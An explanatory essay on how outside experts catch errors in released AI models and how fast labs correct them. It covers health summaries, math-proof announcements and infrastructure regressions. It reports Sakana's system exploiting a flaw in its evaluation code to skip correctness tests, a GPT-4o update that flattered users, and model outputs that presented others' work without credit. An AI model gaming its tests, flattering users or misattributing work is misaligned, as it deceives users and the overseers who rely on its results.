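# How Outside Experts Find Errors in AI Models After Release

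## What does it mean for outside experts to find an AI model's errors after release?

Companies that build AI models (labs) test them before release, but people outside the labs still find mistakes afterwards. Some of these people are specialists, such as doctors, mathematicians or engineers, who recognize wrong answers in their own field. Sometimes they tell the lab, and sometimes the lab fixes the mistake.

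One such case became public in January 2026. It involved Google's AI Overviews, short summaries written by generative AI that appear above ordinary search results. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* reports that people who looked up the normal range for liver blood tests got "normal" values that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Specialists warned that someone with serious liver disease could mistake their results for normal and skip follow-up care. The Guardian, a British newspaper, investigated, and the entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is dated 2 January.

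After the newspaper took its findings to Google, the company removed the summaries for specific liver queries, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Android Authority reported the removal on 12 January 2026 in *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* names two of the queries and reports that neither brought up an AI Overview any longer. Slightly reworded versions still could, so Google had apparently removed particular outputs without changing the system that generated them.

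Five things had to happen here, and every case of outside correction needs all five:

1. Someone competent sees the output.
2. That person recognises the error.
3. Somebody reports it.
4. The lab confirms it.
5. The lab fixes it.

People see errors without recognising them more often than one might think. The person most likely to search for a liver test range is presumably a patient with a page of results, who is unlikely to notice what the summary left out. In the third step, a national newspaper reported the error, which puts more pressure on a company than a lone liver specialist filling in a web form. The fourth step happened out of public view, and Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals. A lab with many reports also has to sort them by validity, novelty and seriousness before anyone works on them.

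### Errors, lags and shares

A model error is a false statement, an invalid argument, faulty work or unintended behaviour that a released AI system produces. This is broader than "hallucination", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The liver summary, for example, would have been faulty work even if every number in it had been correct for somebody.

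*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses the related term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. A flaw report is a structured account of a flaw with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.

The expert crowd is the people outside the lab who know a field well enough to recognise a model's errors in it, and who act without central direction. For some theorems, the crowd may be only a dozen people.

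Two intervals measure how fast the process runs. Detection lag is the time from an error's first public appearance to the first outsider recognising it. Correction lag is the time from the first report to the lab's fix or public correction. In the liver case, the correction lag was about ten days, though neither the start nor the end date is exact. The detection lag is unknown because no public record shows when the summary first appeared. Neither lag includes the time between recognition and the first report, when someone outside knows about the error and the lab does not.

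Precision and recall measure how well outside experts find a model's errors. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of all real errors that get reported. If a model makes 1,000 distinct errors and outsiders report 40 suspected errors, 30 of which are real, precision is 75% and recall is 3%.

Even good reporters sometimes report errors that aren't there, so their precision falls short of 100%. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results that an internal model had produced, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 outside assessments of them. An early audit of the chapter on quantum parallel repetition had questioned a condition that seemed reversed. In the typeset manuscript, the condition requires an average probability of failure to exceed a threshold, with success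 written as $W_i$ and failure as $\overline{W_i}$. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditor read the condition as a statement about success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but the published audit now withdraws the objection.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows the total number of errors. No confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains in those 18 assessments, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to find an error does not verify a proof.

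### What counts as a release

"Release" most obviously means making a new model available to the public, but it also includes updates to existing products, which the lab may not announce. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says "we didn't proactively announce it", because staff expected the change to be subtle. This was a regression, a loss of quality caused by a change to a model or to the software around it. Unannounced regressions are hard for outsiders to investigate because they must first notice that something changed.

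A lab can also publish its model's results without releasing the model. Outsiders can then check the published text but cannot question the model further. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts reviewed the attempts, and OpenAI reassessed one that it had first thought likely to be correct.

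### Why testing before release leaves errors behind

Errors surface after release largely because models then handle far more queries than they did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries. With a billion queries a day, users would encounter that failure about 10,000 times daily.

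Jones and colleagues offer a partial solution. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it draws out the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so on the first try. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But somebody has to specify the behaviour in advance, and the method assumes that test queries resemble real ones. It therefore suits dangers a lab already worries about, and seems much less suited to errors nobody thought to test for, such as a wrong date for a medieval charter.

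Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but they can be expected to make errors about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, such as a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example). The way models are scored can hide these errors. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

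Meanwhile, the range of questions people ask keeps widening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for more kinds of tasks as they continue using it, and that its user base is becoming more global and diverse. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a company figure reported by Bloomberg and cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

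Labs bring in specialists, though not on that scale. Medicine is probably among the best-covered fields. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. It also reports "billions of messages a week" about health. If that means two billion, all the physicians' reviews to date equal about 0.035% of one week's messages. A sample that size is large enough to estimate how often common failures occur, but it will miss most of the rare ones. The network also averages only about ten physicians per specialty, spread over 49 languages, so many combinations of specialty and language have no reviewer.

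Developers can also miss errors in uses they did not plan for. In its review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that the company had no deployment tests for sycophancy. *FLARE-AI* argues that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, especially in settings they did not contemplate. Outsiders are more numerous than the lab's staff, know more subjects, and are independent of the lab. But they lack somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind the equivalent in software security.

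### Testers, ratings and monitors

Labs have other ways to learn about errors that are easily mistaken for an expert crowd. Hired testers may know just as much, but the lab chooses them and decides what they look at. Experienced model designers do OpenAI's in-house "vibe checks", and their expertise is in how a model should behave, not in medical or scientific subjects. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports of specified kinds of fault, is somewhere between hired testing and an expert crowd, because participants choose where to look but the company decides which reports count.

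Some ordinary users who rate an AI model's answers cannot tell whether an answer is right. A thumbs-down comes with no explanation, and a thumbs-up may mean only that the user found the answer pleasant. A lab can still test a new model by replaying conversations in which users marked an answer as wrong, but ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an AI assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and those ratings appeared in about 2% of their conversations.

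Automated monitoring can check more responses than people can. OpenAI runs software over live health traffic to flag possible factual errors, and the company reports that the share of responses with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. That figure leaves out errors the software misses because it makes the same mistake as the model. A person with independent knowledge of the subject can help catch those errors.

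### How many reports to expect

The first three of the five steps multiply, and a made-up example shows how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose that ChatGPT or a similar system shows the same error 10,000 times in private conversations. One viewer in 200 is competent to judge it, one in 10 of those notices, and one in 50 of those who notice sends a report. The expected number of reports is

$$10{,}000\times\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{50}=0.1,$$

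and the chance that the lab receives at least one is $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%. Fifty competent people saw the error and five recognised it, and most likely the lab heard nothing.

If the same error appears in a public post that a million people see, the expected number of reports at the same rates is 10, and the chance of getting none is below 1 in 20,000. About 300,000 views would give a 95% chance of at least one report.

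At these rates, if the error appears 10,000 times a day, the first expert recognises it after about five hours on average, and the first report arrives after about ten days. Nearly all of the wait for a report comes after an expert has first recognised the error.

None of these rates is measured, so the result is only as reliable as they are. The competent share can vary the most. One in 200 might be reasonable for a common medical question, but one in 20,000 could be closer for a specialised theorem. At that rate, a million views would yield an expected 0.1 reports, the same as in the private case. However, a public post may attract people who know the subject, which would raise the share.

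Cider Chat users rated 2% of conversations, which equals the reporting rate of one in 50 but measures something different. The 2% includes praise as well as complaints, and it is a share of all conversations, not only those where someone noticed an error. A usable flaw report also takes much more effort than the single click needed for a rating.

How often people notice a model's errors probably depends on how finished its output looks. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in a smaller share of conversations when Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or code, than when it didn't. The difference was 3.7 percentage points. The share in which they pointed out missing context was also 5.2 points lower. These were users in general, not experts, and some may have checked the output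 outside the chat.

The calculation also assumes that each expert's chance of noticing an error is independent of the others', and this assumption probably does the most to overstate how well the crowd finds errors. Some errors are obvious to anyone in the field, while others go unnoticed by everyone. Suppose that all competent viewers notice the same one error in ten and miss the other nine. The average noticing rate is still one in 10, and a million views still produce an average of 10 expected reports per error. But the obvious error now gets about 100 reports and the rest get none, so the chance that any given error reaches the lab is about 10%, however many people see it.

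## How quickly do outside experts find errors in results that a lab announces?

Outsiders found something wrong within about a week, and usually sooner, after each of four public announcements by labs between February 2025 and August 2026. Such announcements are close to the best case for outside correction because they put one claim in front of many competent people at once.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

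In the third week of February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites AI software to run faster. It translates operations written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run directly on Nvidia chips. It then generates many variants of each kernel, checks their output for errors, times them and keeps the fast ones. Sakana claimed that the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch.

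Users on X tried to reproduce the speedups that Sakana claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer and could not. One of them measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to a 24 February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases the exploit let the system avoid the test for correct output, and a kernel can run very fast if it doesn't have to compute the right answer. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologized and said it had made its tests more robust and was revising its paper.

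Sakana had tested its kernels, but the tests were faulty, and rerunning them would have produced the same wrong result. Users on X got a different result because they measured the speed themselves. The difference between a claimed speed-up of up to 100 times and a threefold slowdown was clear without careful statistics.

### The ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them as open or solved. Around the weekend of 18 October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. By 22 October he had deleted the post, according to Olson (2025) in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

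Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, from Particle.news, reports that OpenAI researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts.

Bloom did not have to check any mathematics, because the mistake was about what his own label meant. Few other people could have settled the matter so quickly.

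It is debatable whether this was a model error. Finding a forgotten solution in the literature is useful work, and the false statement that spread was Weil's. Olson, however, writes that GPT-5 presented the answers as its own. Outsiders who check an announcement examine both the model's output and what the lab's staff say about it, and the staff's statements are often easier to refute.

### First Proof

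The third case involved unpublished proofs. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) from research mathematics. They kept their own solutions encrypted until 14 February. OpenAI posted its model's ten attempts that day, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct.

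Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported that mathematicians had already pointed to potential holes in at least one of the six. The article is dated 14 February, so the first objections came within hours. On 20 February OpenAI announced that it now believed its attempt at problem 2 was incorrect, citing the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by the community.

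Unusually, the checkers could compare each attempt with the organisers' solution. They also had good reason to be suspicious, because the organisers had tried the problems on AI models and received a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the proofs were correct. Even so, several of OpenAI's attempts were still under review on 20 February, after six days of checking by specialists.

For a second round, the organisers ran the test themselves on four publicly available systems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that an anonymous jury of 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. The results came out on 10 June. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems, and three problems were not solved by any system.

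Unlike a crowd, a jury has to judge every answer, including the dull ones. In February, anyone could pick a proof and look for errors, and a proof that attracted nobody stayed unchecked. But judging every answer took a lot of labour. If all four systems answered all ten problems, 30 specialists graded 40 answers.

### Credit in "Ten advances"

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of its Astra model in a paper of nearly 250 pages. The announcement claimed that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison (2026) quoted this phrase the same day in *1st August 2026*. By 4 August, OpenAI had removed it from *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

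Meanwhile, mathematicians had been reading the paper. Experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* said that two of its most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without proper credit. One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. The other result shows that some groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) are not sofic, which means that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues traced its key step to two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, posted a summary of the result on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site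 for mathematicians.

The critics disagreed about how bad this was. Miller called it research misconduct and said OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his work. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI promised small updates to the paper that week.

Outsiders took longer to correct their own mistaken objection to chapter 6, which came from a bar lost in a PDF. Sienicki and Sienicki say it was withdrawn on 25 August, 24 days after OpenAI's announcement.

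### How long the corrections took

| Case | Announcement | Detection lag | What the lab did | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's speed-ups | Third week of February 2025 | A few days at most | Admitted the flaw by 24 February and strengthened its tests | About a week at most |
| Ten Erdős problems | Around 18 October 2025 | About 4 days at most | Deleted the post by 22 October | About 4 days at most |
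| First Proof, problem 2 | 14 February 2026 | Probably under a day | Judged the attempt incorrect on 20 February | About 6 days |
| Credit in "Ten advances" | 1 August 2026 | About 3 days at most | Removed the "no progress" claim by 4 August and promised updates to the paper | About 3 days at most, for the announcement |

Most of these figures are upper limits, because the public record often shows only that a correction had happened by a certain date. The detection lag for "Ten advances" also assumes that OpenAI changed its wording because somebody had objected. The lag for First Proof assumes that the gaps people pointed out on the first day were in problem 2, the only one of the six attempts that OpenAI later gave up on.

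The labs corrected these results quickly partly because the corrections were easy to make. Anyone can delete a post in seconds, and OpenAI could retract a proof without changing the model that wrote it. Sakana had to repair its evaluation code, which takes more work, but much less than retraining a model. A lab that had to change how a model behaves would presumably need much longer.

### Why outsiders were so fast

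In all four cases, outsiders could examine the evidence themselves by measuring Sakana's speed-ups, looking up the Erdős problems or reading OpenAI's proofs. A dispute from September 2026 is harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians the same day, so the objection came at least as fast as any in the table. But readers can't tell from a proof whether it draws on somebody's unpublished work. Settling that would probably require private drafts and the company's own records.

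Critics could also post their objections on X, MathOverflow and Bloom's website, which already had readers who could confirm or refute them, so nobody had to depend on a reply from the company.

Bold claims helped outside experts find errors because they attracted readers and were easy to refute. If a company announces that a problem has seen no progress for a decade, one relevant paper from 2019 is enough to cast doubt on the claim. A vaguer claim, such as that a model has become better at group theory, is harder to refute because no single paper would contradict it.

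The finders named in news reports, Beyer, Bloom and Miller, also had something to gain. Miller was defending the credit for his own work, and Beyer worked for another AI company. Rivals quickly commented on the Erdős post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. Competitors have the skill and the motive to check each other's claims, although the motive is presumably weaker when all of their models make the same error.

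The last advantage was that the claims were easy to check. Timing a kernel takes little effort, Bloom only had to explain his own website, and Miller already knew the argument.

All four cases had all of these advantages, so comparing them does not show which ones matter most. A comparison within "Ten advances" is more useful. Chapter 8 is about the maximum volume of a certain kind of convex body. Sienicki and Sienicki found two assessments of it, neither of which confirmed an error. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to verify independently. The question was still unresolved on 27 August, nearly four weeks after the announcement.

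Chapter 8 had the same publicity and places for discussion as the rest of the paper, and similar rewards for anyone who found a mistake. The main difference was probably the amount of work needed to check it, since recognising a borrowed argument is much easier than reconstructing pages of missing analysis.

The number of assessments also varied by chapter. The collection had three of chapter 5 but only one each of chapters 4, 6 and 9, even though this was one of the most closely watched mathematics papers of the year.

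### Why famous cases overstate the usual speed

A list of corrected errors leaves out every error that nobody has found yet, and this makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that errors appear at a steady rate throughout one year, and that each takes a year to find on average, with an exponential distribution. At the end of the year somebody lists all the errors found so far. The share of errors on the list is

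$$\int_0^1 \left(1-e^{-(1-t)}\right)dt = e^{-1} \approx 37\%,$$

and their average detection lag is $3-e \approx 0.28$ years, or 3.4 months. The true average is 12 months. The person who made the list has recorded every date correctly and still underestimates the lag by a factor of more than three.

Choosing famous cases adds a second bias, because publicity attracts more people to check the claim. Journalists are also more likely to write about a bold claim that is refuted within days than about a specialist who quietly corrects a minor lemma three years later. Slow cases do sometimes become public. Google's 2024 paper on its medical model Med-Gemini included an invented brain structure, and the error made the news only in 2025.

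The table is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast outsiders can find errors when everything favours them. A fair estimate of their usual speed would need a sample of errors, including ones nobody has found, and would have to track each from the time it was made. Wikipedia's edit histories allow something close to that, but no comparable public record exists for the answers of AI models.

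### What computer-checked proofs leave to experts

One part of checking mathematical results is becoming much faster. People or models can write a proof in a programming language called Lean so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. An author marks any unproved step with the word "sorry", and a complete certificate has none of these markers in its proof. OpenAI's model wrote Lean certificates for the main results of all ten chapters of "Ten advances".

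If a certificate is complete, experts don't need to search the formal proof for an invalid step. The complaints about "Ten advances" fit this, since those that held up were mostly about credit and exposition.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the proposition encoded in Lean, $T_{\text{formal}}$, from the theorem in the manuscript, $T_{\text{published}}$, and the achievement the lab advertises, $C_{\text{advertised}}$. Lean's kernel verifies only $T_{\text{formal}}$. Someone still has to confirm that it means the same as $T_{\text{published}}$, and then judge whether the published theorem is as new and important as the lab claims. The statement about a decade without progress was part of $C_{\text{advertised}}$, so the certificates did not verify it.

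A formal statement can contain errors that are easy to overlook. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so $3-5=0$. If someone wants a theorem about natural numbers smaller than 5 and writes the condition as $n-5<0$, no natural number satisfies it. The theorem is then trivially true because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it whatever its conclusion is.

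Models do make mistakes of this general kind and can fail to notice them. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of self-checking by AI. One of them bounded an integral with a method that fails when the function both rises and falls. The AI agent could not complete the proofs and kept proposing more drastic rewrites. Eventually a human constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were false. The project now recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

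The agent got stuck on those three statements because they were false and had no valid proof, which was a clue that something was wrong. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because its proof succeeds and the certificate is complete, so nobody has a reason to look again.

Reading a formal statement can take far less time than reading a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. That leaves little room for the formal statement to differ from the announced result, and a number theorist who knows Lean could probably check it in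 minutes. A result in a field that Mathlib does not cover would take longer to check, because each new definition could also be wrong.

Writing a proof in Lean can also uncover old human mistakes. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes one in a published proof behind a well-known result in quantum complexity theory. Because of a typographical error, the printed theorem required a parameter $k$ to be at least $md$, where $m$ and $d$ are two other parameters of the problem, but a later stage of the proof needs $k \ge 400\,md$. A human reader could easily overlook the missing factor of 400, but Lean will not accept the later step without it. The theorem's conclusion holds once the condition is corrected.

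Checking whether a result credits earlier work is a separate task, and it has been much slower than the table suggests. In May 2026, a reviewer of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture said that it did not credit very similar ideas in the literature, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In June, Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof organisers, described an "egregious" lack of citations in the second round. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. The complaints about "Ten advances" followed in August.

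On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* committed the company to better citations in future releases. Individual complaints had received responses within days, but this general commitment came about five months after the first complaint. Similarly, when Google removed particular liver summaries, it corrected those outputs but not whatever had produced them.

### The October 2026 release

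The October announcement came with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, a far larger release than any before it. OpenAI put them in a public repository with a procedure for revisions and a log of changes. The next day it withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI may have found the error itself, so this case is not clear evidence about outsiders, but it shows how one mistake can spread through papers that build on each other.

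By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal for frontier research. They found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

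The first four days produced three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which amount to about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts if each affected a different one. The real share with mistakes is probably higher. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, which its developers tried on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. Those eleven preprints may not be typical, but if only a fifth of the 722 manuscripts contained a mistake of that kind, there would be about 144 to find, compared with the 17 corrections made in the first four days.

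Tools like this could take over some of the work, provided they don't miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. In another of OSVerify's trials, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician, then repaired it after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. As with Sakana's kernels, repeating similar checks added little, and a different check found the fault.

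Human experts are still needed to confirm what such tools report, to check that formal statements match the problems they are meant to express, and to trace where the ideas came from. Few experts are available for each problem. In the second First Proof round, 30 mathematicians judged 40 answers. At that ratio, the October release would need about 540 judges, and a paper like the 199-page one on the zeta function would take far longer to judge than a lemma.

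## Why do labs sometimes miss what users are telling them?

People who use a model every day often notice only that its answers have become worse, whereas a critic of an announced result can point to one false claim. The same question may also get a good answer on the next try. Anthropic received many complaints of this kind in August 2025 and again in March 2026, and each time it took a month or more to work out what was wrong. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when the users who tried out a faulty update liked it.

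### Three faults at once in Claude

In early August 2025 some users began to complain about Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

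One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached all of its own platforms by 16 September.

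The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that answered one request would probably answer the follow-ups too, so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected the large models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

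The last fault was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the most likely. The calculation runs across several chips, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit ones. As a result, different steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped altogether. Engineers had seen a version of this in December 2024 and written a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been masking a deeper bug in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

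Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its small model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and Anthropic reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

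Anthropic gives several reasons why this took so long. Its evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models, did not pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that marks only the final result will miss a mistake that the model corrects along the way, though a user who sees it may well be annoyed. Privacy rules that protect users also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

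The faults were probably missed mainly because each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed like ordinary maintenance.

### How a fault hides in the complaint rate

Some made-up complaint rates show how little a small fault changes the total. Suppose that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones. If a fault touches a share $f$ of requests, the overall complaint rate is

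$$0.01(1-f)+0.05f = 0.01+0.04f.$$

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests raises the complaint rate from 1.00% to about 1.03%, which adds about three complaints per 10,000 requests to the usual 100. A fault that affects 16% of requests raises the rate to 1.64%.

To find out whether a rise is real, the lab can compare a group of requests from before the change with a group from after it. Statisticians often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of catching a real difference. By that standard, each group needs roughly

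$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

requests, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two complaint rates. For the rise to 1.64%, that is about 5,000 requests. For the rise to 1.03%, it is about 1.5 million.

A lab with millions of users can quickly collect the 1.5 million requests needed to detect the smaller fault, but the formula assumes that nothing else changed between the two groups. Complaint rates presumably also change when an outage annoys users, a rival's new model raises expectations, or many beginners sign up. If the rate normally varies between 0.95% and 1.05% from week to week, then a week at 1.03% is unremarkable. Counting more requests won't help, because it only measures that variation more precisely.

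The real situation is probably worse than the example. In *Reading Between the Lines*, only about 0.2% of developers' turns with Google's coding assistant contained extremely negative messages. If both complaint rates in the example were ten times lower, each group would need nearly 16 million requests. Sticky routing also makes complaints cluster, since someone who gets fifty bad answers in a row may complain once or not at all.

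The same complaints become far more useful if the lab knows which server produced each answer, because it can then compare faulty servers with healthy ones on the same day. If users complain about 5% of answers from the faulty servers and 1% from the healthy ones, roughly 300 requests from each group are enough to detect the difference. A fault that touches 0.8% of traffic supplies that many within about 40,000 requests. Changes in public mood affect both groups equally, so they don't distort the comparison. The lab does not know in advance that it should compare servers, and may have to try software versions, chips and regions too. But even if it makes a thousand such comparisons, with a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare, it needs only about 900 requests from each group.

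Anthropic had no clear way to make this connection in August 2025. OpenAI built one that October, after users had complained for weeks about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown anything wrong. The Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it, and was soon triaging more than 100 reports a day. Engineers found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. They also explained why some answers switched language mid-sentence, a bug that had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They did not find one large fault behind all the complaints.

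OpenAI missed a problem that mattered a great deal to some Codex users. johnzfitch recounts in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a release on 1 October 2025 began removing settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. On certain machines, numerical programs started by Codex then silently fell back on much slower code. One test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI was unlikely to find this by tracing conversations to its own hardware, because the problem arose on users' machines.

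A developer reported a fault in Codex to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, giving its cause, steps to reproduce it and timings. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault had lasted 99 days, but complaints during that time that Codex felt slow could have had any number of causes, so they gave OpenAI less to work with than this report did.

### Three more changes, in Claude Code

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Six months later, users of Claude Code began to complain again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes to the software around the model.

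| Change | Start | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

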